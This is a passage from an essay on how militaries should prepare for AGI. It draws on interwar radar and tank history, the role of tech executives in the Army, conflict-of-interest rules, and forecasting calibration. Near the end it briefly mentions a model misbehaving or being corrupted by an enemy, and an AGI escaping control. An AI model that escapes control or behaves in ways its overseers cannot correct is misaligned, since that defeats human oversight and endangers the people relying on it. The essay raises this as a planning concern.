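The trials had no radar until after April 1937. Officers gave the operations room the kind of positions they expected radar to supply, and controllers used them to direct the fighters. When the bombers flew straight from a known starting point, the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn at will, the controllers had to keep working out new courses, and some fighters missed. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 trials, the controllers could bring a fighter within three miles of a bomber that changed course, height and speed.

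Tizard contributed a rule of thumb for interception. If the fighter flies toward the bomber's path so that both courses make the same angle with the line between the aircraft, the courses form two equal sides of a triangle, and aircraft of equal speed will meet at its tip. A controller could judge the angle by eye, and the RAF called it the "Tizzy angle."

The scientists learned from the airmen too. In 1938 a team from Bawdsey, the research station that succeeded Orfordness, studied how operators read their screens and passed on reports. They found that airmen with six months of daily practice did this better than the scientists. Other researchers sat in fighter operations rooms and suggested changes, most of which the RAF adopted at once. In 1939 Dowding asked for a permanent section of scientists at his headquarters. The Air Ministry history explains that the RAF's own technical officers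 were more interested in the equipment than in the wider implications of using it. Civilians at headquarters could also tell the researchers at Bawdsey what the next radar sets needed to do. This work helped turn the radar stations, control rooms and fighters into the network the RAF fought with in 1940.

People didn't always get along. Dowding complained more than once that others were planning trials at Biggin Hill without telling him. Good advice also didn't always lead to timely equipment. Purbeck Radar recounts that Tizard foresaw well before the war that a working system would push German bombers into attacking at night. Yet airborne radar for night fighters became effective only in 1941, too late for most of the Blitz.

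### Tizard and Lindemann

The quarrel between Tizard and Frederick Lindemann shows that giving scientists access does not guarantee good advice. Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and a friend of Winston Churchill, joined the committee in 1935. He pressed for aerial mines, which aircraft would drop in the path of bombers, and other devices that his colleagues thought a distraction from radar. The novelist C. P. Snow, who was not at the meetings and strongly favored Tizard, later wrote that they "did not know half an hour's harmony" after Lindemann arrived (quoted in Chicago Boyz, 2014).

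Lindemann also took his complaints to Churchill, who attacked the committee's work in writing. In a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard told Lindemann that he did not mind his discussing the work with Churchill to produce new ideas, but objected that Churchill had attacked without first asking for his views. Letters held by the Royal Society show that three of the outside members had resigned by early September 1936 and that the air minister dissolved the committee. It soon returned with the radio physicist Edward Appleton in Lindemann's place.

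Lindemann remained influential after the quarrel. Churchill became prime minister in May 1940 and relied on him heavily, and Tizard and Blackett soon resigned from the committee's successor. By then the coastal radar stations were working. If Churchill had been in office in 1936, Tizard might have had much more trouble protecting the radar program.

Lindemann was sometimes right, and even Douglas, who called him "the evil genius of radar", thought him a good statistician. In 1941 Lindemann had an assistant check photographs taken by British bombers at night, which produced information Bomber Command badly needed. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it.

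A rule on financial conflicts of interest would not have excluded Lindemann, who was a professor with no product to sell. The committee was better protected by having several members qualified to recognize a weak idea, and by trials at Daventry and Biggin Hill that did not depend on anyone's reputation. A commander who takes all advice on AGI from one brilliant person lacks both the other experts and the trials.

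### Skilled laboratories in France and America

France had people who could have built a radar network. Pierre David, at a state radio laboratory, detected aircraft by radio in 1934, the year before the Daventry experiment, and a French company put a set for spotting obstacles on the liner *Normandie*. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, write that French leaders never settled on one line of development or fitted radar into their ideas about fighting, and that talent drifted to private firms. Their account is brief background to a fictional scenario about 2040, so it cannot show how much each problem mattered. But David clearly lacked the route to senior commanders that Tizard's committee and Dowding gave Watson-Watt.

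The US Navy's researchers also started early. In 1922 two navy radio scientists noticed that a ship passing on the Potomac River disturbed their signal, and they proposed using the effect to detect enemy vessels. The navy gave them little support. The Naval Research Laboratory began serious work on aircraft detection in the 1930s, and a battleship carried one of its radar sets in the fleet's exercises in early 1939. The laboratory had the skill, but the fleet took years to become involved.

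The US Army's Signal Corps laboratories also built a good radar, and it worked on December 7, 1941. Two privates on the north coast of Oahu picked up the Japanese planes more than 130 miles away and telephoned the army's information center. The lieutenant on duty, who had worked there only once before, assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the privates not to worry. Nobody at the center that morning had the job of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, a problem the British had been working on since 1937. *Making vision into power* (Judkins, 2008) applies a modern model of military acquisition to British radar. Equipment is only one of eight things that need attention in that model, which also include training, doctrine and organization.

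### Why the British partnership worked

The British officers and scientists shared the narrow problem of getting fighters to bombers in time. Much the same scientists achieved less on a committee on air offense, which Tizard also chaired from January 1937 and which discussed bombs, aircraft armament and gunnery. Nobody gave that committee a question as precise as Tizard's about the bomber ten minutes from the coast. Campbell reports that Douglas regretted the air staff had not made more use of the committee, and Bomber Command went to war with little idea of how badly its crews navigated at night.

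The scientists also had no radar set to sell. In 1935 Watson-Watt drew a state salary and could have reported a failure at Daventry without losing a contract, though he did profit later, when the government awarded him £50,000 in 1952. The Air Ministry seems to have cared about this independence. Its committee on aeronautical research originally drew many members from the aircraft industry, but after a reorganization in 1935 it consisted of scientists from government departments and universities. Manufacturers joined the radar work to build equipment that state scientists had already shown to be useful.

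State funding let the ministry move Watson-Watt's staff from one laboratory to another and then attach some of them to a headquarters. The scientists accepted secrecy, though it kept them from publishing. In return, officers showed them exercises and control rooms that few civilians saw.

AGI as a whole meets these conditions poorly. It presents no single problem comparable to finding a bomber, although particular military uses of AI do. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for companies that sell to the military, and hold shares in them. A researcher who says that AGI is two years away may be sincere, but their shares are probably worth more if investors believe the prediction.

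Most of the money for frontier AI is private, so no minister can send a company's best researchers to a headquarters. A small public laboratory could manage the first year of radar work, with ten people and some wooden masts, but it could not train a frontier model. Secrecy is also a greater obstacle, because developers hide their methods from competitors and often from customers, while the military can show its plans only to people with clearances. Some researchers also refuse military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against helping Project Maven analyze drone footage, and the company did not renew its contract.

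### Soldiers and developers at Fort Bragg

Soldiers and private developers have nevertheless worked well together on a narrow problem. In 2020, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began a series of exercises in which it used Maven software to find and strike targets. Developers from Palantir and other companies watched soldiers use the software, heard their complaints and changed it between exercises. The corps's commanders wanted the software and gave the developers real problems to solve.

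Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's CSET, who studied the corps in 2024, reported that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough because the corps was mostly exercising, while the 2003 headquarters was at war. It also measures only how much work the staff could do, so it doesn't show whether they chose the right targets. Still, the corps's work resembles Biggin Hill in that users and builders kept correcting each other.

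The software improved even though the companies had products to sell. Soldiers could see for themselves whether a new screen helped, so a developer had little to gain by misleading them.

The conflict of interest mattered more later, when the department had to decide how much to rely on the product. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that Palantir is now the Pentagon's primary AI platform. After Daventry, by contrast, the British government controlled the radar program and could hire different manufacturers for different parts. Once a corps has built its procedures around one company's software, switching will be expensive, even if the original engineers were honest.

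### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to bring in the industry's knowledge more directly. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Three more executives joined in June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the first group advised on munitions supply chains, helped place software developers in operational units, and worked on applying methods from self-driving cars to robots at sea and in the air. The Army has released few details, so outsiders can't judge how much the advice helped.

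Nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed for Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had done it. The executives could keep their jobs at companies that sell to the Pentagon. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the commissioning ceremony. Sankar's reported holdings of Palantir stock and options exceed $200 million, according to The Next Web. In July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, MeriTalk reported.

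The Army now says members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures and cannot help choose vendors, and lawyers review each task they receive. The executives can still do business with the department in their civilian jobs, which was the main complaint in 2025.

These rules reduce the risk of favoritism by keeping people from working on what they know best. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Sankar could not work on any AI program as a reservist but had been very helpful with managing talent. That help may well be useful, but the Army did not need an AI executive to provide it.

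The rules are also a poor fit for broad advice, and advice about AGI will often be broad. Suppose a member tells a general that AI will soon transform ground warfare and that the Army should move faster. No contract is at stake, and the advice may be right, but it improves the prospects of every company that sells AI, including the member's own.

Members of the detachment must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, and they can work remotely. Some have spent time with units, which helps. But the Bawdsey scientists worked on radar full time for years, and it's hard to see how anyone could learn a headquarters' problems that well in fourteen days a year.

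### The expert reserve and the GenAI.mil task force

The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security calls for a looser arrangement, a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would help with national security problems as needed. The White House gave the federal Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve. The deadline fell in early October, and the office could meet it by beginning to set up the reserve.

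Such a reserve could include professors and nonprofit researchers as well as company staff, so it could be more independent than Detachment 201. But the memorandum has no rule on conflicts of interest. Existing federal law covers temporary government employees but may not cover every unpaid or contracted adviser, so coverage depends largely on how the government takes people on. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* presents the watchdog group's complaint that the head of the Office of Personnel Management had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a partner in a federal technology hiring program. The alleged conflict is much the same kind that the reserve would have to manage.

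The Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force starts with the users. Two captains lead it, Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force. Collins reports that it has placed technical experts in operational units, including the XVIII Airborne Corps. An expert who works with a staff can learn which reports take too long and what people do when a model gives a bad answer. The Bawdsey teams did similar work in fighter control rooms.

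But those teams belonged to the organization that designed the radar, so if operators could not read a screen, the researchers could take the problem back to the laboratory. The task force can change a procedure or the instructions to a model and pass complaints to the supplier, which may or may not act on them. Because its mission is to speed adoption, it is also better placed to show units how to use AI than to tell senior officials when a use isn't worthwhile.

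### Conflict of interest against ignorance

The military could avoid the conflict by keeping company experts out, but without people who understand the technology, it would have to either trust the vendor or guess. Emil Michael, for example, feared a shutdown during an operation, though he soon dropped the concern. Officials who understood how Claude was installed could have told him from the start that it was unfounded.

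The danger of using an expert with a conflict of interest depends largely on how quickly someone else can check the advice. If a Palantir engineer promises a faster map display, the next exercise will test that claim. If an executive says that AGI will make an armored brigade obsolete, the claim may not be proved wrong for ten years, and by then the money will have been spent. The military should therefore use company experts freely to explain and repair systems, but rely on people without a stake to decide what to buy or how seriously to take a forecast.

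Some of these people could come from the companies, provided they left and sold their shares. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Reviews by Ethics Officials for Conflicts of Interest* (2025) found that twelve senior officials had removed potential conflicts by selling assets, stepping back from particular decisions or resigning outside posts. Selling shares is better than stepping back when the government wants the person's advice on those decisions. Federal law lets full-time officials, but not most part-time advisers, postpone the capital gains tax when they sell for this reason.

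Experts' independence also depends on what happens to them when they report bad news. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that in January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI team drawn partly from the private sector and said the department would treat barriers in "test and evaluation" as operational risks. Some testing rules probably do waste time, but an expert who has sold every share may still hesitate to report a failed test if their boss regards testing as an obstacle.

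### Closer matches to the scientists of 1935

Government testing bodies resemble the Tizard Committee more than Detachment 201 does. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ technical staff on public salaries, and both have tested models from frontier developers. Their staff can compare several companies' models without owning a stake in any of the companies. But both bodies depend on the companies for early access and can't match their pay.

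America's nuclear weapons agency has tried something closer to the radar partnership. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Neither side could do this alone, because the company is not supposed to know which answers are dangerous and the agency has no frontier model. In 2025 they announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. The problem is narrow, and both sides accept the secrecy. Anthropic still has a product to sell, but government scientists judge the results.

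University researchers are the closest counterparts to Hill and Blackett. Most can't afford to train a frontier model, and many have consulting contracts or shares of their own, but they can study open-weight models in detail and say in public when a claim is weak. Nonprofit evaluators who work inside the developers see stronger models than professors do, but on terms the developers set. The Army already has some channels between soldiers and researchers, such as the partnership between an innovation outpost and an Army research program described in *Army Outpost, Catalyst Pathfinder Program* (Bennet, 2026).

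Most of these people lack regular contact with a commander who has a problem and will act on the answer. A testing institute can report that a model finds software flaws quickly, but it can't say how a headquarters should handle a thousand of them within hours. For example, a small group of scientists with security clearances and no shares in AI companies could join Cyber Command and work full time on one such question, with company engineers on call to explain the models.

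They could even begin before the technology arrived, as the RAF did at Biggin Hill. Human specialists could stand in for a stronger model, answering a staff's requests at the speed and accuracy the scientists expected from next year's systems. The officers would learn what to ask for and which decisions they could no longer make in time. In 1936 Tizard could tell the RAF roughly what radar would supply, which was a bomber's approximate position some minutes before it reached the coast. Scientists could write a similar description for a model they expected within a year, but nobody can yet write one for AGI.

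## What doubt inside a defense establishment tells us

No trial can yet show whether an officer who doubts AGI is right, because nobody can describe in detail what such a system would do. Using the interwar analogy to diagnose institutions seems to avoid this problem. The argument is that some militaries dismissed tanks and carriers for bad reasons and suffered for it, so an institution that dismisses AGI today is probably failing in the same way.

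This argument relies on a biased sample. Writers keep citing tanks, carriers and radar because those weapons succeeded, and anyone who doubted a successful weapon looks foolish afterward. People also doubted Moffett's airships, Lindemann's aerial mines and the Air Corps' unescorted bombers, and they were right, but few essays on innovation credit them.

Tuck (2023), who teaches strategic studies at King's College London, cites the historian Michael Neiberg's remark that much military history tries to explain why the winners won. People then tend to assume that the winners had the newer ideas. Murray describes a similar problem in his chapter for *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), where he complains that a rush to judgment after the Second World War distorted how people understood the development of armored warfare.

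### How much a dismissal should change an estimate

A military's doubt is evidence against a technology only if militaries doubt bad technologies more often than good ones. Militaries seem to doubt nearly all new technologies. In *Book Review*, an introduction to several reviews of a book on military information technology, Grossman writes that naysaying regularly accompanies technical change in war, from the machine gun to drones.

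Suppose that of 100 new technologies, 50 later prove decisive and 50 disappoint, and that militaries dismiss 60% of the decisive ones and 80% of the disappointing ones. These figures are invented for this example.

| Invented example | Dismissed | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved decisive | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Disappointed | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Someone who knew nothing else would give any of these technologies a 50% chance of proving decisive. On learning that the military had dismissed it, that person should consider only the 70 dismissed technologies, of which 30 proved decisive:

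$$P(\text{decisive} \mid \text{dismissed}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 43\%$$

The dismissal lowers the estimate by only about seven percentage points. Acceptance would have been more informative, because 20 of the 30 accepted technologies (67%) proved decisive.

A writer who studies only the decisive technologies sees only the top row, where the military's judgment looks poor because it was wrong in 30 of 50 cases. Across all 100 cases, it was right 60 times.

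But the diagnostic argument is about the organization, so it needs a second calculation. Suppose that half of all institutions are failing, that failing ones dismiss 90% of new technologies, and that sound ones dismiss 70%. These figures are also invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. A single dismissal then raises the chance that the institution is failing from 50% to about 56%. If sound institutions dismissed only 30%, the chance would rise to 75%, and "probably failing" would be a fair description.

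Doubt is more informative when it responds to evidence. If an institution dismissed only 20% of decisive technologies but 80% of disappointing ones, its dismissal would cut the estimated chance that a technology is decisive from 50% to 20%. If it dismissed everything, its dismissal would not change the estimate.

Hugh Dowding doubted radar and John Herr, the cavalry chief, doubted tanks, but only Dowding's doubt seems to have depended on test results. Dowding would presumably have withheld funding if the Daventry test had failed, so his decision to fund radar was evidence in its favor. Herr would probably have opposed tanks however well they performed, so his opposition was weak evidence against them.

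### When British innovation did harm

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist, studies militaries that innovated and became weaker, and is writing a book on the subject (Schar School, *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?*, 2025). In *Military Magic* (2022), he argues that innovation tends to do harm when a state's commitments are growing and its military resources are shrinking. Senior officers then gamble on a radically new capability and cut older ones to pay for it. In war they find that the new capability can't do the job alone and that the cuts have left them vulnerable. Their units have to relearn the old methods while fighting.

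One of Kuo's cases is British armor. After the First World War, the British army had a larger empire to police and much less money. J. F. C. Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart promised to solve this problem with fast formations, made up almost entirely of tanks, that would win battles with little help from infantry or artillery. The army adopted much of this thinking. As Tuck summarizes Kuo's argument, British doctrine was radical and forward-looking, but it put too much emphasis on tanks and too little on combined arms, meaning the close cooperation of tanks, infantry and artillery. German panzer divisions included infantry, artillery and engineers that trained to fight alongside the tanks.

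In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British tanks repeatedly attacked without enough support, and German anti-tank guns destroyed them. In June 1942 the British lost the Battle of Gazala despite having more tanks than their opponents. They did much better at El Alamein that autumn, where infantry advanced behind massed artillery fire, much as they had in 1918. Other things had also changed, including the arrival of new American tanks and the German commander Erwin Rommel's shortage of fuel. But greater numbers had not been enough at Gazala, so the return to older methods probably helped too.

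A British officer who insisted in 1930 that tanks needed infantry and artillery beside them would have been right, though he would have sounded like a reactionary.

Historians disagree about this case. Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, finds that British armor doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935. He thinks it went wrong when the army suppressed a new manual on tank training and mechanized the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. If Kuo is right, the army should have listened to its doubters more, but Searle's account suggests that opponents of reform did much of the damage. Searle also blames false assumptions about tank design, tactics and the future battlefield, so on either account the army went to war with ideas it had not tested well enough.

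Kuo's conditions don't fit the Pentagon well at the moment, because the American defense budget is growing. They fit some allies better. In 2021 the British government promised more money for cyber and space forces and cut the number of tanks it would keep from 227 to 148. Tuck quotes Boris Johnson, then prime minister, as saying in 2021 that nobody used tanks anymore. Russia invaded Ukraine with large numbers of tanks in February 2022. Many of them did badly, but both armies have kept using tanks.

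### The analogy's record since 1990

Defense planners have already used the interwar analogy once, to prepare for the military revolution that Andrew Marshall expected. The quick American victory in the Gulf War of 1991 persuaded many others that this revolution had begun. In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, offered the German blitzkrieg as a model for transforming the US military. He argued that it was revolutionary because of how the Germans combined new and existing capabilities.

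The largest program of that period was the army's Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles, robots and sensors joined by one network. The vehicles would be much lighter than existing tanks, so aircraft could carry them to a war quickly. Their crews would use the network to find and strike the enemy from a distance, so they would need less armor. In Iraq, however, attackers hid bombs beside roads and fired from close range, where information from a network was a poor substitute for armor. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, canceled the vehicles in 2009. Plummer (2025) says in *The Case for Caution* that the program cost tens of billions of dollars and its technology never matured.

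Other parts of the vision worked. *Transforming Military Power since the Cold War*, a 2013 book by Theo Farrell, Sten Rynning and Terry Terriff, finds that networks and some new doctrine made American, British and French forces more effective. It also finds that smaller standard units made the US Army easier to use, but that Future Combat Systems failed.

In 2000, an officer would have been right to doubt that a network could replace armor, but wrong to doubt that networks would matter at all. No one could have used the interwar analogy to tell which doubt was justified, because that depended on the details of the plan, such as how a light vehicle would survive an ambush.

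The US Army had made an even bigger bet in the 1950s. It expected both sides to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield, so it broke up its regiments and created the Pentomic division, whose five "battle groups" could spread out and survive. Money was part of the reason. President Eisenhower was spending heavily on nuclear bombers, and an army with atomic weapons could hope for a larger share of the defense budget. According to Plummer, the battle groups were too small for a long fight, commanders had trouble directing the scattered units, and the weapons proved politically unusable.

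Plummer says the Pentomic transformation took nearly a decade. The formations themselves lasted only about six years, since the army began converting divisions in 1956 and started replacing the design in 1962. The Pentomic division is still awkward for Rosen, who wrote in *Winning the Next War* that he had searched for clear-cut cases of bad innovation in the US military and found none. Kuo includes the division among his cases.

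The case also shows that "dismissed" and "accepted" are crude categories. The army was right that nuclear weapons were enormously important but wrong about how to organize an infantry division in response. A military could make the same mistake with AGI by correctly predicting that it will arrive and then building the wrong force for it.

Plummer calls these episodes a graveyard of American defense revolutions, but they too are a biased sample, because they leave out successes such as the navy's missile submarines. The navy set up a special office for submarine-launched missiles in 1955 and had its first submarine armed with them on patrol five years later. The failures Plummer describes show that premature reorganization can be expensive, but we can't use them to estimate how often it goes wrong.

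### Four positions on AGI

Plummer, a former army officer and defense official who now works at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the Pentagon to use AI wherever it already works, such as intelligence analysis, logistics and administration. He opposes reorganizing the services or rewriting their doctrine around AI until it is far more reliable. In the meantime, he wants Congress to pay to replace old computer systems and to require independent testers to try to break any AI system before it helps choose or strike targets. He also wants much more experimentation in the field. He thinks a revolution could still come later, and his proposals would prepare for one.

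Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology at Georgia Tech, is far more skeptical. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI appearing by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. Part of his argument is that AI firms and defense contractors can both make money from exaggerated hopes and fears. He also thinks people extrapolate from contested data using dubious models.

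Lindsay's main argument is that sensors can observe, weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but only people can judge what a war is for and what it is worth. He cites the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Lindsay worries that leaders will expect too much of AI and start wars it can't win, and that officers who depend on it will lose skills.

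Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who wrote RAND's paper on five problems AGI might create, take no firm position on when it will come. With three other editors, they introduce *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) by presenting the contributors' disagreements as choices for governments. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival, since nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could hide or move its weapons. He still takes seriously the risk that AGI could help small groups build terrible weapons, which shows that a person can doubt one claim about AGI and accept another.

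In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning under uncertainty because leaders rarely get to choose their crises. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly had not planned for the worst results. Chorev and Predd therefore want officials to prepare for AI crises whether those officials are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. This is sensible as long as the preparations are cheap, because a government can't afford to prepare fully for every imaginable crisis.

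Mark Beall, another former Pentagon official, wants much more. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists and policymakers in Washington, he says the United States may have 1,000 days before AGI. His program, "protect, promote, prepare", includes tighter controls on technology that China can use, faster military adoption of AI, and research on a huge scale into keeping AI under control. He also wants a treaty with China, plans for attacks on AI facilities and researchers and, if necessary, nationalization of AGI development.

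Beall compares Washington's inattention with Pearl Harbor and September 11, which he calls failures of imagination. This is the diagnostic argument again, with its usual weakness that people forget the many imagined disasters that never happened. But Beall also offers direct evidence in the warnings of people who build the systems. Because he mentions a May 2025 American agreement with the United Arab Emirates, his 1,000 days will end in early 2028 at the soonest.

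Zweibelson, writing for Marine Corps University Press, is at least as alarmed as Beall. He sorts people into "boomers", "doomers" and "groomers". The boomers expect AI to remain a useful tool under human control, and he describes them as being in denial. That description assumes they are wrong, which is what he needs to prove, though he concedes that delays and bottlenecks might still vindicate them. The defense establishment has believers in AGI as well as doubters, so it makes little sense to give one diagnosis for the whole establishment.

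### How the skeptics' premises have held up

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked a large set of AI forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since most of what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

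Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but models had reached 94% by September.

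Todd has a side in this debate, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he reports his own misses, and most of his evidence is numbers that anyone can check. Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which a military has particular reason to care about. Models scored 82%, and the median forecast was 62%.

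Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. People underestimated how well the models would do on tests, but not how fast they would change the economy. Doubt about sudden military transformation has therefore held up better than doubt about what the models can do.

These results count against part of Lindsay's argument. Company leaders had a motive to exaggerate, but over this period their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with nothing to sell. Lindsay also gives *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, as an example of false precision, but Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as that scenario. *AI 2027* even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

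No benchmark can refute Lindsay's argument about judgment, because we can't tell from a mathematical proof whether its author cares. The main question is whether the work requires caring. A planner might need to care about a war's purpose to choose its aims, but AI has found proofs that mathematicians who cared a great deal had failed to find. If most cognitive work is more like proving theorems than choosing aims, AI could transform a military without meeting Lindsay's definition, which requires superiority in every area. His estimate could then be correct and still mislead a defense planner.

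Plummer's premises, which concern reliability, have held up better. He points out that language models confidently state falsehoods and that camouflage can fool computer vision. In one test, marines got close to an autonomous system undetected by hiding in a cardboard box. Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, described the test in a book in early 2023, so the system predates every current model. Models have also become more reliable since Plummer wrote. Todd reports that most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. But 80% is far too low for choosing targets, and current models still fall short on ordinary office work.

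One of Plummer's premises looks weaker now. He says commercial AI does well in predictable settings with plenty of clean data, which a battlefield can't provide. That is fair for ground combat, but in cyber operations attackers already use commercial models against people who are trying to stop them. His case for waiting is therefore stronger for an armored brigade than for a unit that defends networks.

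### What American officials say and do

Some defense leaders are enthusiastic about AI. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that Hegseth told SpaceX employees in January 2026 he would reject any AI model that "won't allow you to fight wars". An unnamed Pentagon official said the department wanted tools that would help troops identify targets and strike them faster.

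Commanders in the same report were more careful. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but that people first had to be confident it would direct violence only where they intended. His command's senior enlisted leader talked mainly about using AI for administrative work. The head of the air force's special operations command told Congress that during the Iran war, AI bots had converted top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds so that drone operators could use it.

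Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET told SecurityWeek that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is about new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, she said, which includes avoiding friendly fire and civilian deaths. This caution has little in common with Herr's. Bradley said what result he feared and how confident he would need to be, and his command is using AI in the meantime.

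None of these officials said whether they expect AGI. An admiral who worries about AI choosing targets might think AGI is two years away, and an official who wants faster targeting might think it will never come. Observers can easily mistake silence about AGI for doubt, or enthusiasm for AI (such as the renaming of the Pentagon's AI office) for preparation.

Adopting AI helps a military prepare in some ways, by giving it computing power and people who know the models' faults. But a headquarters that uses AI for everything has more to lose if a model misbehaves or an enemy corrupts it. Preparing for AGI means deciding, for example, who would check a company's claim to have built it and which systems to disconnect if an AGI escaped control. A military could make these decisions while using very little AI itself.

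### Telling good doubt from bad

A doubter is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Outsiders can look for signs of calibration without knowing whether AGI is coming.

One sign is a stated probability, with a date and a definition. "I don't believe the hype" can't be wrong. "There is a 10% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to run this headquarters' planning for a week without help" can be. One forecast proves little, since unlikely things do happen, so an institution should make many forecasts about nearer events and keep score. The Brier score is a simple way to do it. If $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

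$$(p - x)^2$$

and lower is better. A staff officer who gave 5% to something that happened scores about 0.90, and a colleague who gave it 50% scores 0.25. After fifty such questions, both would know whose doubts to take seriously.

A defense staff could now also get a second opinion on its estimates from AI forecasters in minutes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI forecasters have no long record on questions like AGI, so their opinion would be more useful for events a few months away.

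A doubter should also be able to name evidence that would change the estimate. Plummer does this fairly well. He would reconsider once operators trusted the tools and independent testers had failed to break them, though he doesn't say how much testing would be enough. Lindsay at least gives a probability, but he names no result that would raise it. Even strong evidence would only slightly raise an estimate that close to zero. If new evidence is ten times as likely when AGI is coming as when it isn't, someone who started at 20% should move to about 71%, while someone who started at 0.1% should move only to about 1%.

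Believers should meet the same standard. If early 2028 passes without AGI, Beall should be able to say how much less likely he thinks AGI is. A believer who extends the forecast by another thousand days each time it fails is no better calibrated than a doubter who finds a new objection after every result.

The third sign is that the establishment makes cheap preparations despite its doubt. If preparing costs $C$ and would avoid a loss of $L$ if AGI arrives, it is worth doing when the probability of AGI exceeds $C/L$. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a set of plans and exercises costs $5 million and would avoid $1 billion in damage. They are worth the cost if the chance of AGI is above half a percent, so an officer who puts the chance at 5% should support them. The same officer could reasonably oppose reorganizing the whole army, which would cost billions and do harm if AGI never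 came.

Some preparation makes sense even for someone as skeptical as Lindsay. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A Chinese government that expected an American company to build AGI next year might consider attacking the company's data centers. An American planner would need a response to that threat even if AGI were impossible.

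Signs that an organization is failing are often visible without any analogy. In the interwar years they included Gamelin's control over what officers published and the chief of infantry's threat to court-martial Eisenhower. Today an inspector might ask whether a staff has tried the newest models, whether an officer can safely disagree with the commander about AI, and whether the loudest doubters are people whose jobs AI would threaten. The inspector should also ask whether people who report failed AI tests get into trouble, because an organization that is enthusiastic about AI can suppress bad news as easily as a skeptical one.

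Outsiders can't see much of this, since the department's best estimates may be secret. They will have a good chance to see more in January, when the public version of the AI Futures Steering Committee's report is due. A report that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5%, explained what would raise that figure and listed some inexpensive precautions would be a healthier sign than one that called AGI inevitable and did none of those things.
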